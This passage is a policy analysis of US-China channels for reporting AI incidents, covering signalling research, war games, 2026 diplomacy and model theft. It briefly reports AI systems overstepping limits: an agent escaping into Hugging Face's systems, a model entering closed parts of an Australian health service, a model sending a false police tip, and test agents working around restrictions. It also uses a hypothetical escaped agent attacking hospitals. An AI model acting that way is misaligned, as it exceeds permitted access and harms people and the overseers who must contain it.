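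Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even a private threat might be believable, because it can damage relations on other matters. The state that receives the threat may revise its whole view of the sender. A government that cares little about the issue has a reason not to take that risk, so making the threat conveys some information.

*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports a survey experiment in which public threats were slightly more credible than private ones, the opposite of the Berlin study's ranking. The researcher asked 1,203 American citizens to judge how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis, and randomly varied several features of the crisis to separate their effects. Both kinds of threat made the country seem more likely to stand firm. However, the respondents read a short, clear description of each threat. They did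 not have to pick it out of months of speeches and cables, which is where Katagiri and Min think private messages have their advantage.

All this work is about threats, but after an AI incident the sender would usually want to reassure its rival. Reassuring a rival in private is probably harder than threatening one. A government that bluffs may have to fight or back down when its rival refuses to yield, while one that falsely denies an attack gains time at once and suffers only if it is caught. In the hospital case, Beijing would call the attack an accident whether or not it was one. Washington would therefore learn little from a private denial unless American defenders could check it, as Carter checked Brezhnev's warning about South Africa.

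### Secret acts that the rival can see

Governments can also send messages by acting in secret. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo use Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as an example. From March 1969, American bombers attacked North Vietnamese bases there. The administration hid the raids from the public, but the North Vietnamese knew about them because their bases were being bombed.

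Carson and Yarhi-Milo ask whether a rival can understand a secret signal and has reason to believe it. Part of their answer, as Myrick (2020) explains in *Why So Secretive?*, is that covert operations are politically dangerous at home. A president who runs one risks a scandal if it comes out, and an adversary who knows this can infer that the president cares about the matter. The potential scandal is similar to an audience cost, except that the leader may escape it.

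This argument is more compatible with the Berlin findings than it first appears. Carson and Yarhi-Milo explain why secret actions can be credible, and Katagiri and Min find that actions of any kind influenced the White House more than words did. But the bombing did not bring North Vietnam to terms, so a rival may understand a covert signal and still reject it. A rival could also fail to recognise a covert signal about AI. If an American service secretly disabled part of a Chinese data centre as a warning, the operators might blame a faulty power supply.

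### How much citizens mind secrecy

If voters did not punish secrecy, leaders would risk less at home by acting covertly, and a covert operation would be a weaker signal of their resolve. Myrick tested attitudes toward secrecy in November 2018 with three experiments, each on a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Each respondent read about two invented crises, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. In one crisis the US government told the public about its intervention, and in the other it kept the intervention completely secret. Respondents rated the government's actions from 1 to 7, then learned whether the operation had succeeded and rated them again. In every version, many civilians died but no Americans did.

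In the first and third experiments, the government sent either a small military force or money and weapons. In the second, it always sent a force, and some respondents read that more than 80% of the public opposed interfering. In the third, respondents in the secret condition learned that military experts thought secrecy would make no difference to the outcome.

| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before the result | Effect of secrecy after the result | Effect of success |
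|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Force or money and weapons | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2. With or without public opposition | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| 3. Secrecy had no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Respondents disliked secrecy, but they cared much more about success. In the first experiment, they gave an average rating of about 3.1 to an operation that sent money and weapons openly and failed, and about 4.1 to one that sent them secretly and succeeded. Myrick found no evidence that secrecy bothered people more when the operation used military force or went against public opinion, but secrecy did bother them more when it served no military purpose. When she repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 adults, who gave only one rating after reading everything, secrecy mattered even less.

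For Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument, this means that a leader confident of success risks fairly little by acting covertly. The rival may then see the operation as a sign of confidence as much as of resolve.

The results may be less encouraging for quiet coordination on AI than they look. Myrick told her respondents that an operation had worked. If two spy chiefs stopped a dangerous AI system before it did any damage, voters would see no success to weigh against the secrecy, but a failure would probably become public. Her scenarios also involved helping rebels, and voters might react differently to a secret arrangement with China.

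Myrick (2023), in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, studies something closer to such arrangements. She asked American adults about secret talks on security and economic agreements, and varied the government's reason for secrecy. People generally disliked secret negotiations, but were more willing to accept them when the talks involved sensitive information or when secrecy made an agreement more likely. They were less willing when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

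Governments could honestly use the first justification for keeping a channel for exchanging details of AI failures secret, since those details might help attackers. Kurizaki's argument is harder to defend to voters. He argues that private threats work because a leader can back down without political damage at home, which is close to the reason for secrecy that Myrick's respondents liked least.

Governments sometimes have unnamed officials talk to reporters, hoping to get the benefits of both secrecy and publicity. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments on nationally representative samples to argue that such disclosures can raise support for using force because people infer that the policy is working. A leak about a successful exchange with Beijing might reassure Americans in the same way, but it would also give Chinese officials a reason to say less next time.

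### Simulated AI crises

RAND has tried to learn how officials might handle an AI crisis by having them act one out. Its "Day After" exercises last two hours and usually have 10 to 16 people play the president's senior national security advisers. By October 2025 Girven, who works on the programme, had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

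*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise closest to the hospital case. A cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and utilities across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world, and at first the players don't know who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks.

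RAND ran this scenario four times, starting in the spring of 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The players' intended message to China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the AI had acted alone, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

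The players therefore asked for better ways to trace an attack to its source. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. Smith and colleagues give the examples of protecting infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous machines. An early message to Beijing could arguably be another such step. Asking what Chinese networks were experiencing would commit Washington to nothing, and the answer might help to show who was responsible.

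Players in a second exercise split over cooperation with China for a different reason. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and an American company then announces that it has already built AGI. Over six runs, players who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Players who worried most about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Their advice also depended on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage. A lasting advantage is the condition that most threatens restraint in the repeated game.

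The largest of these exercises was about a pandemic. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and several governments and groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The main questions they debated included when to threaten or retaliate, but Shenk and colleagues do not list the question of what to tell a rival. RAND has also run such exercises in Europe. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet.

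In all these games the players advise a single government. They can recommend calling Beijing, but they never find out whether anyone answers or whether they would believe the answer. In the cyberattack scenario, RAND also told the players that the AI had acted alone, which settled the hardest question for them. Real officials might still disagree about that a week later, especially if Beijing had been the first to suggest it.

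Four runs are also very few. The 50 players formed only four groups, and one persuasive former official can sway a whole group. Even if all four groups had made the same choice, it might not be what most groups would choose, since a choice that only 47% of groups would make still has about a one in 20 chance of turning up in all four. RAND picked the players for their experience and interest in AI, not at random, and adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. It designed the exercises to find out what officials would want to know and have ready, and they do that well enough.

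A game that tested private messages would need a second team playing China, preferably people who had worked in the Chinese system. The organisers could let some pairs of teams communicate secretly and limit others to public statements, then compare how often the two groups mistook an accident for an attack. They would need dozens of pairs to detect anything but a very large difference.

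## AI incidents: today's channels and what intelligence services could add

American officials know little more than the players in RAND's game did about whether Beijing would answer a call. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and had held at least one round of talks on AI, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or whether those staff would have to reply.

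### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported four days later that he and Xi had agreed their governments would hold talks on AI. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since a single meeting in May 2024. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the Chinese announcement gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals, and could begin within four to eight weeks.

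They began about four months later, on 20 September, when economic officials from the two countries discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue and said it took place within the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

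Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. It produced no formal agreement on AI, as Kelly and colleagues note, but each government published a list of what the leaders had settled. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) promises an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

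Finance and trade officials negotiated the September arrangement, which is published and non-binding. It helps that these officials meet often, since September's trade round was their eighth. But their role also ties the channel to disputes over tariffs and computer chips, during which China could suspend it.

Bessent described the channel again in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two countries were establishing a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. His wording suggests the line was not yet working. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that he also wanted to discuss pre-release checks on advanced systems, a topic China's public summary had not listed.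 Neither government had said what counted as a reportable incident or what the recipient of an alert should do.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that AI safety talks "were supposed to take place" alongside the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account of that meeting has one line on the subject, that the two countries should communicate more, prevent AI's security risks and keep it "always under human control". Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not say what they were. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

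### A spoken understanding about weapons

The presidents may have gone further on military AI. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the White House's term for AI). In the same interview, he gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would cover a ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile, while the second probably would not.

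VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks recorded this understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The evidence for it is one American official's account of what the two presidents said to each other. The November 2024 nuclear understanding was firmer because both governments affirmed it.

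The rule distinguishes people from machines, a difference in kind that Schelling thought rivals could recognise, but neither side could observe whether the other was following it. A satellite can photograph a missile launch but can't show whether a person or a machine ordered it. An officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds could also count as "involved", and probably only a spy inside the command system or an intercepted order would reveal this.

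Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. But in the same interview he called Chinese AI models that hackers were using in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said that America's technological lead was the best defence against them. Bessent is setting up a line for reporting accidents while also expecting attacks involving Chinese models, so he may be slower to believe a report that one was an accident.

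### Incidents and how long they stayed hidden

A new capability, more than any accident, seems to have brought the two governments together in May. Karson and Koh write that the American company Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, appears to have changed the Trump administration's approach to the most advanced AI. It also worried Chinese specialists. China also had its own concerns. Xi had spoken of "technological loss of control", and a 2025 national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics as emergencies officials should prepare for.

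Several incidents this year have made the need for a channel more concrete. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped into Hugging Face's systems. In another, in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI was running an internal training and evaluation exercise at the time, according to EconoTimes. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is friendly to the United States, but if an American company's model had entered the Chinese health ministry's computers in the same way, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the CIA.

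The third incident did less damage but went undetected for longer. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip landed in spam. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

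For a channel between Washington and Beijing, the delay matters more than the tip itself. A government can only pass on what it knows, and in these cases the company had to notice the incident first and then decide to tell someone. A fast channel does little good if the developer takes two months to discover that there is anything to report. Karson and Koh concede that domestic incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel now because waiting for better reporting could take too long.

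### Deciding what deserves a message

Someone also has to decide which events are serious enough to report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria, drawn partly from rules for epidemics and financial failures, and applies them to ten incidents. Five called for escalation, meaning that countries had to coordinate a response. Two called for an alert to share information or offer help, and three called for no international response.

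Three kinds of event trigger immediate escalation under this scheme, even if nobody has been hurt: an AI system helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a system. This is comparable to the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox. Existing AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Under California's law, as Gomez and colleagues read it, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A government that relied on such a law might not learn that a model had been stolen until someone used it to cause harm.

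The escaped agent in the hospital case would meet the lost-control test as soon as its Chinese developer noticed, so Beijing would have a clear reason to send a message. Washington would find the criteria harder to apply because the first requires AI to have been a cause, and the analysts watching the break-ins would not yet know whether it was. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was one of the three incidents excluded, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A strict rule about causes could similarly delay an American query about the hospitals during the hours when it would be most useful.

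Gomez and colleagues also offer some support for involving intelligence services. Two of the incidents that called for escalation were influence campaigns linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In one, the GRU paid for fake news articles produced with AI. In the other, a network of more than 280 websites planted pro-Kremlin claims where AI developers would collect them as training data. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent media auditors uncovered both campaigns. Gomez and colleagues write that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed the pattern.

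This evidence shows that intelligence analysis can detect AI incidents that developers miss, but it offers little guidance on whether rival services should talk. Journalists and auditors also helped find the Russian campaigns, and a call to the GRU would very probably not have ended them. The sample is also small, at ten incidents. The researchers chose and assessed these themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

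### Civilian proposals in Washington and Beijing

Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, would leave intelligence services out of the channel. They propose that the State Department run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already tests models from the main American developers. China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and assesses models before release. The American office might have a diplomat as director and a technical expert as deputy.

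Notices would be voluntary and would commit neither government to anything. They would describe technical facts, such as what a system had done and which networks it had reached. The two sides would not use the channel to assign blame or exchange intelligence. Karson and Koh would also exclude clearly hostile acts that one side attributes to a state.

These exclusions would probably help the channel survive, but they leave out some of the most serious events. In one of the five incidents that Gomez and colleagues escalated, a group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. The hospital attack would also be hard to classify at first, since it would look hostile before it looked accidental. American officials would need to know who was responsible before they could tell whether to ask through the channel.

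Chinese experts have proposed similar arrangements. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned before the May summit that one country might mistake a malfunction for an attack. She called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and suggested talks on terminology, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. Parallel exercises sound especially practical because each government could work through the same imaginary incident at home. The two could then compare what they would have told each other without revealing their real procedures.

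Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supports incident reporting and early warning, but insists that both be mutual. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules the United States had defined alone. She also wants developing countries to have a say. A two-country channel like the one Karson and Koh propose could more easily be mutual than give those countries a say.

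An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations warned in May that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and cited Mythos as evidence of how fast the technology was advancing. Western analysts have long linked this think tank to the Ministry of State Security. The essay suggests that people close to China's main intelligence service take the danger seriously, though it doesn't state the ministry's policy. At least in the newsletter's summaries, neither the essay nor the university experts proposed that the ministry operate a communication line to the CIA.

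### Why the services might still be needed

After a serious incident, each government will want to know whether the other caused it on purpose. Karson and Koh exclude this question, but the argument for a channel between intelligence services begins with it. American analysts may have secret evidence, and a regulator in Beijing has no authority to discuss it and probably doesn't know what Chinese hackers are doing. Intelligence chiefs can at least discuss suspicions. They can also pass on an embarrassing admission privately, which might matter to a Chinese leader reluctant to announce that a national champion had lost control of its product.

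The Ministry of State Security's focus on domestic security could help it investigate an incident at a Chinese laboratory. Its officers could enter the laboratory, question the engineers and take the logs, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist intelligence work. The CIA has no comparable power over American companies. If the escaped AI agent came from an American company, the CIA would have to ask that company or the FBI what had happened, and might know no more than the State Department did.

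The United States has also brought AI and intelligence closer together at home. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton coordinates the American intelligence agencies, including the CIA, so he could compare a warning from Beijing with what they had collected. But Bessent leads the talks with China, and it is unclear what part, if any, Clayton's group would play in the incident channel. A Treasury official who received a Chinese alert might not know about an intercepted conversation that confirmed it.

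The Ministry of State Security would be better informed than a regulator, but its promise would be harder to believe. Analysts link it to the Salt Typhoon hackers, so it would be among the first suspects in an attack on hospitals. Even a sincere regulator could give a false assurance, because the ministry could hide the truth from them, much as Khrushchev probably did with Bolshakov.

### The first day, hour by hour

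To see where each route could help, suppose the Chinese agent leaves its test environment at 2 a.m. on a Saturday in December, Beijing time, which is 1 p.m. on Friday in Washington. Three hours later, the first American hospitals lose access to patients' records. By the fifth hour, analysts have connected the break-ins and traced some of the traffic to Chinese networks. They think the attacker could be the Ministry of State Security, criminals using rented computers, or an AI agent that nobody is directing.

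In the sixth hour, American television reports that hackers in China are attacking hospitals. When reporters ask the Chinese embassy, its spokesman denies it sincerely, because nobody in Beijing has spoken to the laboratory. The engineers there discover the escape only in the seventh hour, at 9 a.m., and spend two more hours trying to stop the agent and deciding whom to tell. By the time they inform the Cyberspace Administration, their government has publicly denied the attack and would have to contradict itself to admit the accident.

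A civilian notice would be most useful at this point. If duty officers in Beijing already had permission to send technical facts, they could pass on the agent's network addresses and methods by the tenth hour (11 p.m. on Friday in Washington). Defenders could check the addresses against their records and start blocking them before midnight. If the officers first had to ask their leaders and the answer took 24 hours, as it did during a naval confrontation in 2009, the notice would not arrive until 10 p.m. on Saturday.

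Meanwhile, in the sixth hour, the CIA director asks to speak to the Ministry of State Security. The two agencies have no publicly known standing line, so the request goes through officers in Beijing, and the ministry calls back in the twelfth hour. By then the ministry's people have reached the laboratory. The ministry denies any part in the attack, names the company and offers the logs.

Intercepts might provide more persuasive evidence than either call. If American intelligence had intercepted the engineers' telephone calls at 9 a.m., it would have heard them panicking over a mistake they didn't know anyone else had discovered. East German spies gave Moscow similar evidence in 1983 by reporting that NATO's exercise was only an exercise. But Washington could not tell Beijing why it believed the ministry without revealing that it was listening to the laboratory.

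| Route | Speed | Expertise | Belief | Deniability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Fast, but likely to come before the facts | Usually little | Low, since Beijing would deny an attack either way | None |
| Civilian notice | About an hour with standing permission, a day or more without | High, if the laboratory's engineers help | High for addresses that defenders can check, low for motive | Limited, because many people must see it |
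| Call between services | Several hours without a standing line | Good on hacking, weaker on how the model works | Depends on what other intelligence shows | High |

The hours are invented, but the order of events is plausible. It suggests that the civilian notice should go first, because the hospitals need the addresses before anyone needs to decide who is to blame. Sending the addresses through the CIA might delay them, since officials could treat anything from a secret channel as classified and would then have to clear it before a hospital technician in Ohio could use it.

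Defenders would also have to check the notice for traps. A hostile government could list the addresses of an American hospital's backup service to trick defenders into disabling it. Even an accurate list would not prove that the attack was an accident, because a government that had attacked deliberately and then changed its mind might send the same list. The call between intelligence services would be more useful for judging whether the attack was an accident, provided that Washington could compare the answer with its own evidence.

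### What the locks on nuclear weapons suggest

Rivals might also prevent some incidents by sharing what they know about safety. The United States had to decide whether to do this in the early 1960s, after its engineers developed permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered them for American weapons assigned to NATO forces. Some American officials wanted the Soviet Union to adopt locks too, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one launched on Kremlin orders. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the general idea of the locks in a public speech.

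This kind of sharing avoids the main difficulty of the repeated game. The United States did not need Moscow to promise anything or prove that it had installed the locks. If the Soviet Union used the idea, both countries were safer, and if it didn't, the United States had lost very little. It is hard to tell how much Soviet engineers, who built locks of their own, learned from the American example.

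McNaughton could safely reveal that such locks existed and were worth having, but not their circuit diagrams, which anyone who stole an American weapon could have used to get around the lock. AI developers could make a similar distinction. Anthropic's decision to disconnect its internal evaluations from the live internet is a precaution that a Chinese laboratory could copy without learning how Claude works. A general warning that agents under test tend to work around restrictions would also be harmless. But a full account of how one agent escaped might reveal a software flaw that others could exploit, and details of how a company guards its model weights would help someone steal them.

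Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests that the two countries could start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. This may be harder with AI than with locks for bombs, which don't make the bombs more powerful. A method that keeps an AI agent under control also makes the agent more useful, because its owner can leave it to work alone for longer. A developer that tests whether its model can help design a virus also learns how close the model has come.

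Safety measures can also encourage risk-taking. A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may keep more of them ready to fire, just as a laboratory that trusts its safeguards may give its AI agents more freedom. Americans who expect a dangerous race would therefore want to know how Chinese developers would use safety help before giving it. This concern is weakest for basic precautions, which a careless laboratory lacks and which would not by themselves let it build anything new.

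Much of this knowledge does not need a channel, because companies can publish it, as McNaughton did with the idea of the locks. Thorbecke reports that the Chinese company Tencent recently released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of extreme risks. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had a third party assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Such reports were rare until recently. An analysis that Thorbecke cites found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026.

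Intelligence services are poorly suited to sharing safety methods. Engineers learn to trust a method by testing it, arguing about it and seeing other people find its faults. Secrecy makes all of this harder. Few American laboratories would install a monitoring tool from China's Ministry of State Security, however well it worked.

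## Model theft: whether services that steal can also agree on limits

An agreement between intelligence services not to steal AI models would have to restrain the organisations most likely to steal them. How much the services could agree on depends on who is stealing the models.

As in the repeated game, each government would like to steal without being robbed. But if China's Ministry of State Security copied the weights of an American company's best model, the company would keep its own copy and might not notice the theft. A mutual promise to leave weights alone would also protect American companies more than Chinese ones. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so the CIA can download them, though the developers' training methods and unreleased models are still worth stealing. Satellites were easier to protect through mutual restraint because both superpowers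 depended on their own.

A company that distils a rival's model is usually trying to save money. Its government may welcome the distillation without having ordered it, so a promise between two intelligence services would not stop it. To stop it, the Chinese government would have to regulate its companies through a commerce ministry.

If a criminal gang steals weights and uses them to attack banks, both governments are potential victims. Bessent said the aim of the AI talks agreed in May was to keep powerful models from such groups. But according to TechCentral, he also said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead.

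These cases overlap in practice. A gang can sell what it stole to a spy service, and a military can use a company's methods. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

### The distillation dispute

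On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies sent millions of requests, many through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide customers' locations. They advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

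The agencies accepted that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. They wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing gave the orders.

In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) complain that the advisory offered no evidence. The advisory does list which models each company allegedly distilled, but some of the dates don't fit. DeepSeek supposedly collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, yet the listed sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but Chinese officials could still have used the mismatch as a reason to dismiss the charge.

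China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it. In July it had said that many American companies also distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

Other evidence supports part of the American case. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. In official documents, the Chinese government encourages this technique, known as distillation, but does not tell companies to use it on American models.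 An American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

The same report says the two governments had already discussed the matter privately. In Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators defended the technique but said they were open to acting against actual theft. They made no concrete commitments.

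The American complaint is partly about scale, and Schelling's experiments suggest that rivals have trouble converging on a limit that is a matter of degree. Nobody can say how many requests make distillation "industrial". A rule against using false identities to get round a developer's restrictions would ban a type of conduct rather than limit an amount, and American companies could collect evidence of breaches from their own account records. American developers might find the rule disappointing, because a Chinese company could still use accounts it held openly for distillation. But Beijing could accept such a rule without conceding that distillation is theft.

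### The CIA's interest in Chinese companies

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke at a cybersecurity conference in Washington on the day the advisory came out. According to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *CIA, 중국기업까지 정보수집 대상 확대 시사…AI·반도체도 겨냥* (2026), a Korean account of The New York Times's report, he said that Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology could be legitimate targets. He argued that China had no independent private sector like America's, and that valuable information about advanced technology was no longer found where political and military secrets used to be.

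American governments have long distinguished between spying on foreign companies to inform officials and spying on them to help American companies. A 2014 presidential directive forbids collecting trade secrets to give American businesses a competitive advantage. Nothing in the reported remarks breaks that rule. But a Chinese laboratory that finds the CIA in its network cannot tell whether what the CIA took will go only to officials or also to American companies.

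Beijing did not accept the distinction. According to 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就美国中情局高官公开表示对中国开展间谍活动答记者问* (2026), its commerce ministry accused Washington on 11 September of saying one thing and doing another, citing the 2014 directive and a 2022 order that confirmed it. The ministry did not mention China's own record. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) quotes the spokesperson criticizing the "bandit logic of hegemony" and threatening to use China's Counter-Espionage Law.

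In an October article in Foreign Affairs, David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, called for the United States to end its ban on economic espionage, though only against adversaries such as China and Russia and only in designated technologies. 观察者网's *CIA前高官直说了* (2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post report, quotes a former American diplomat, Peter Chase, who warned that officials would have to choose which companies received the stolen secrets, and that this would invite corruption. President Trump has not lifted the ban. If he did, the United States would abandon the only limit on theft that it has persuaded China to endorse.

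American politicians are also pressing for more intelligence work in this area. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese technology theft (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). On 5 December John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, "broadly confirmed" that a Chinese businesswoman suspected of stealing secrets from the chipmaker Nvidia had ties to Chinese intelligence, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang’s Chinese Spy Ties* (2026). The suspicion may prove wrong, but Ratcliffe would also be the person to call the Ministry of State Security about a stolen model, and its officials would expect him to accuse them.

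### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The closest thing to a tested limit on this kind of theft is the commitment Presidents Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. The arrangement was non-binding, but both leaders published it and the United States backed it with a threat of sanctions, so it was neither tacit nor secret.

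The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) also describes how the two governments planned to carry out their agreement. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well each side had answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases, and a hotline would deal with disputes. The attorney general and homeland security secretary would lead for the United States. The Ministry of State Security and the American intelligence agencies would take part, but law enforcement would be in charge.

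China had always denied hacking for commercial gain, so Xi could make the promise without admitting to anything. Obama was wary and, standing next to Xi, asked, "Are words followed by action?" (Los Angeles Times, 2015).

FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests, and counted how many networks they broke into each month. Lawfare puts the figure at 60 to 70 a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 from the autumn of 2015. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives a high of more than 70 in April 2014 and a low of fewer than five in May 2016. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

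But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) offers several other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using state equipment for private jobs. In 2013 a report by FireEye's Mandiant unit had publicly identified a Chinese army unit as the source of years of corporate theft. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese officers. According to MIT Technology Review, John Carlin, the prosecutor who had led the Justice Department's campaign against economic espionage, gave much of the credit to those indictments.

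The pledge may still have had an effect before it was agreed. According to NDTV, the steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, in the run-up to the agreement, when the Obama administration was openly preparing sanctions. China may have been cutting back to avoid them or to prepare for Xi's visit. The data do not allow the effect of the threat to be separated from that of the negotiation.

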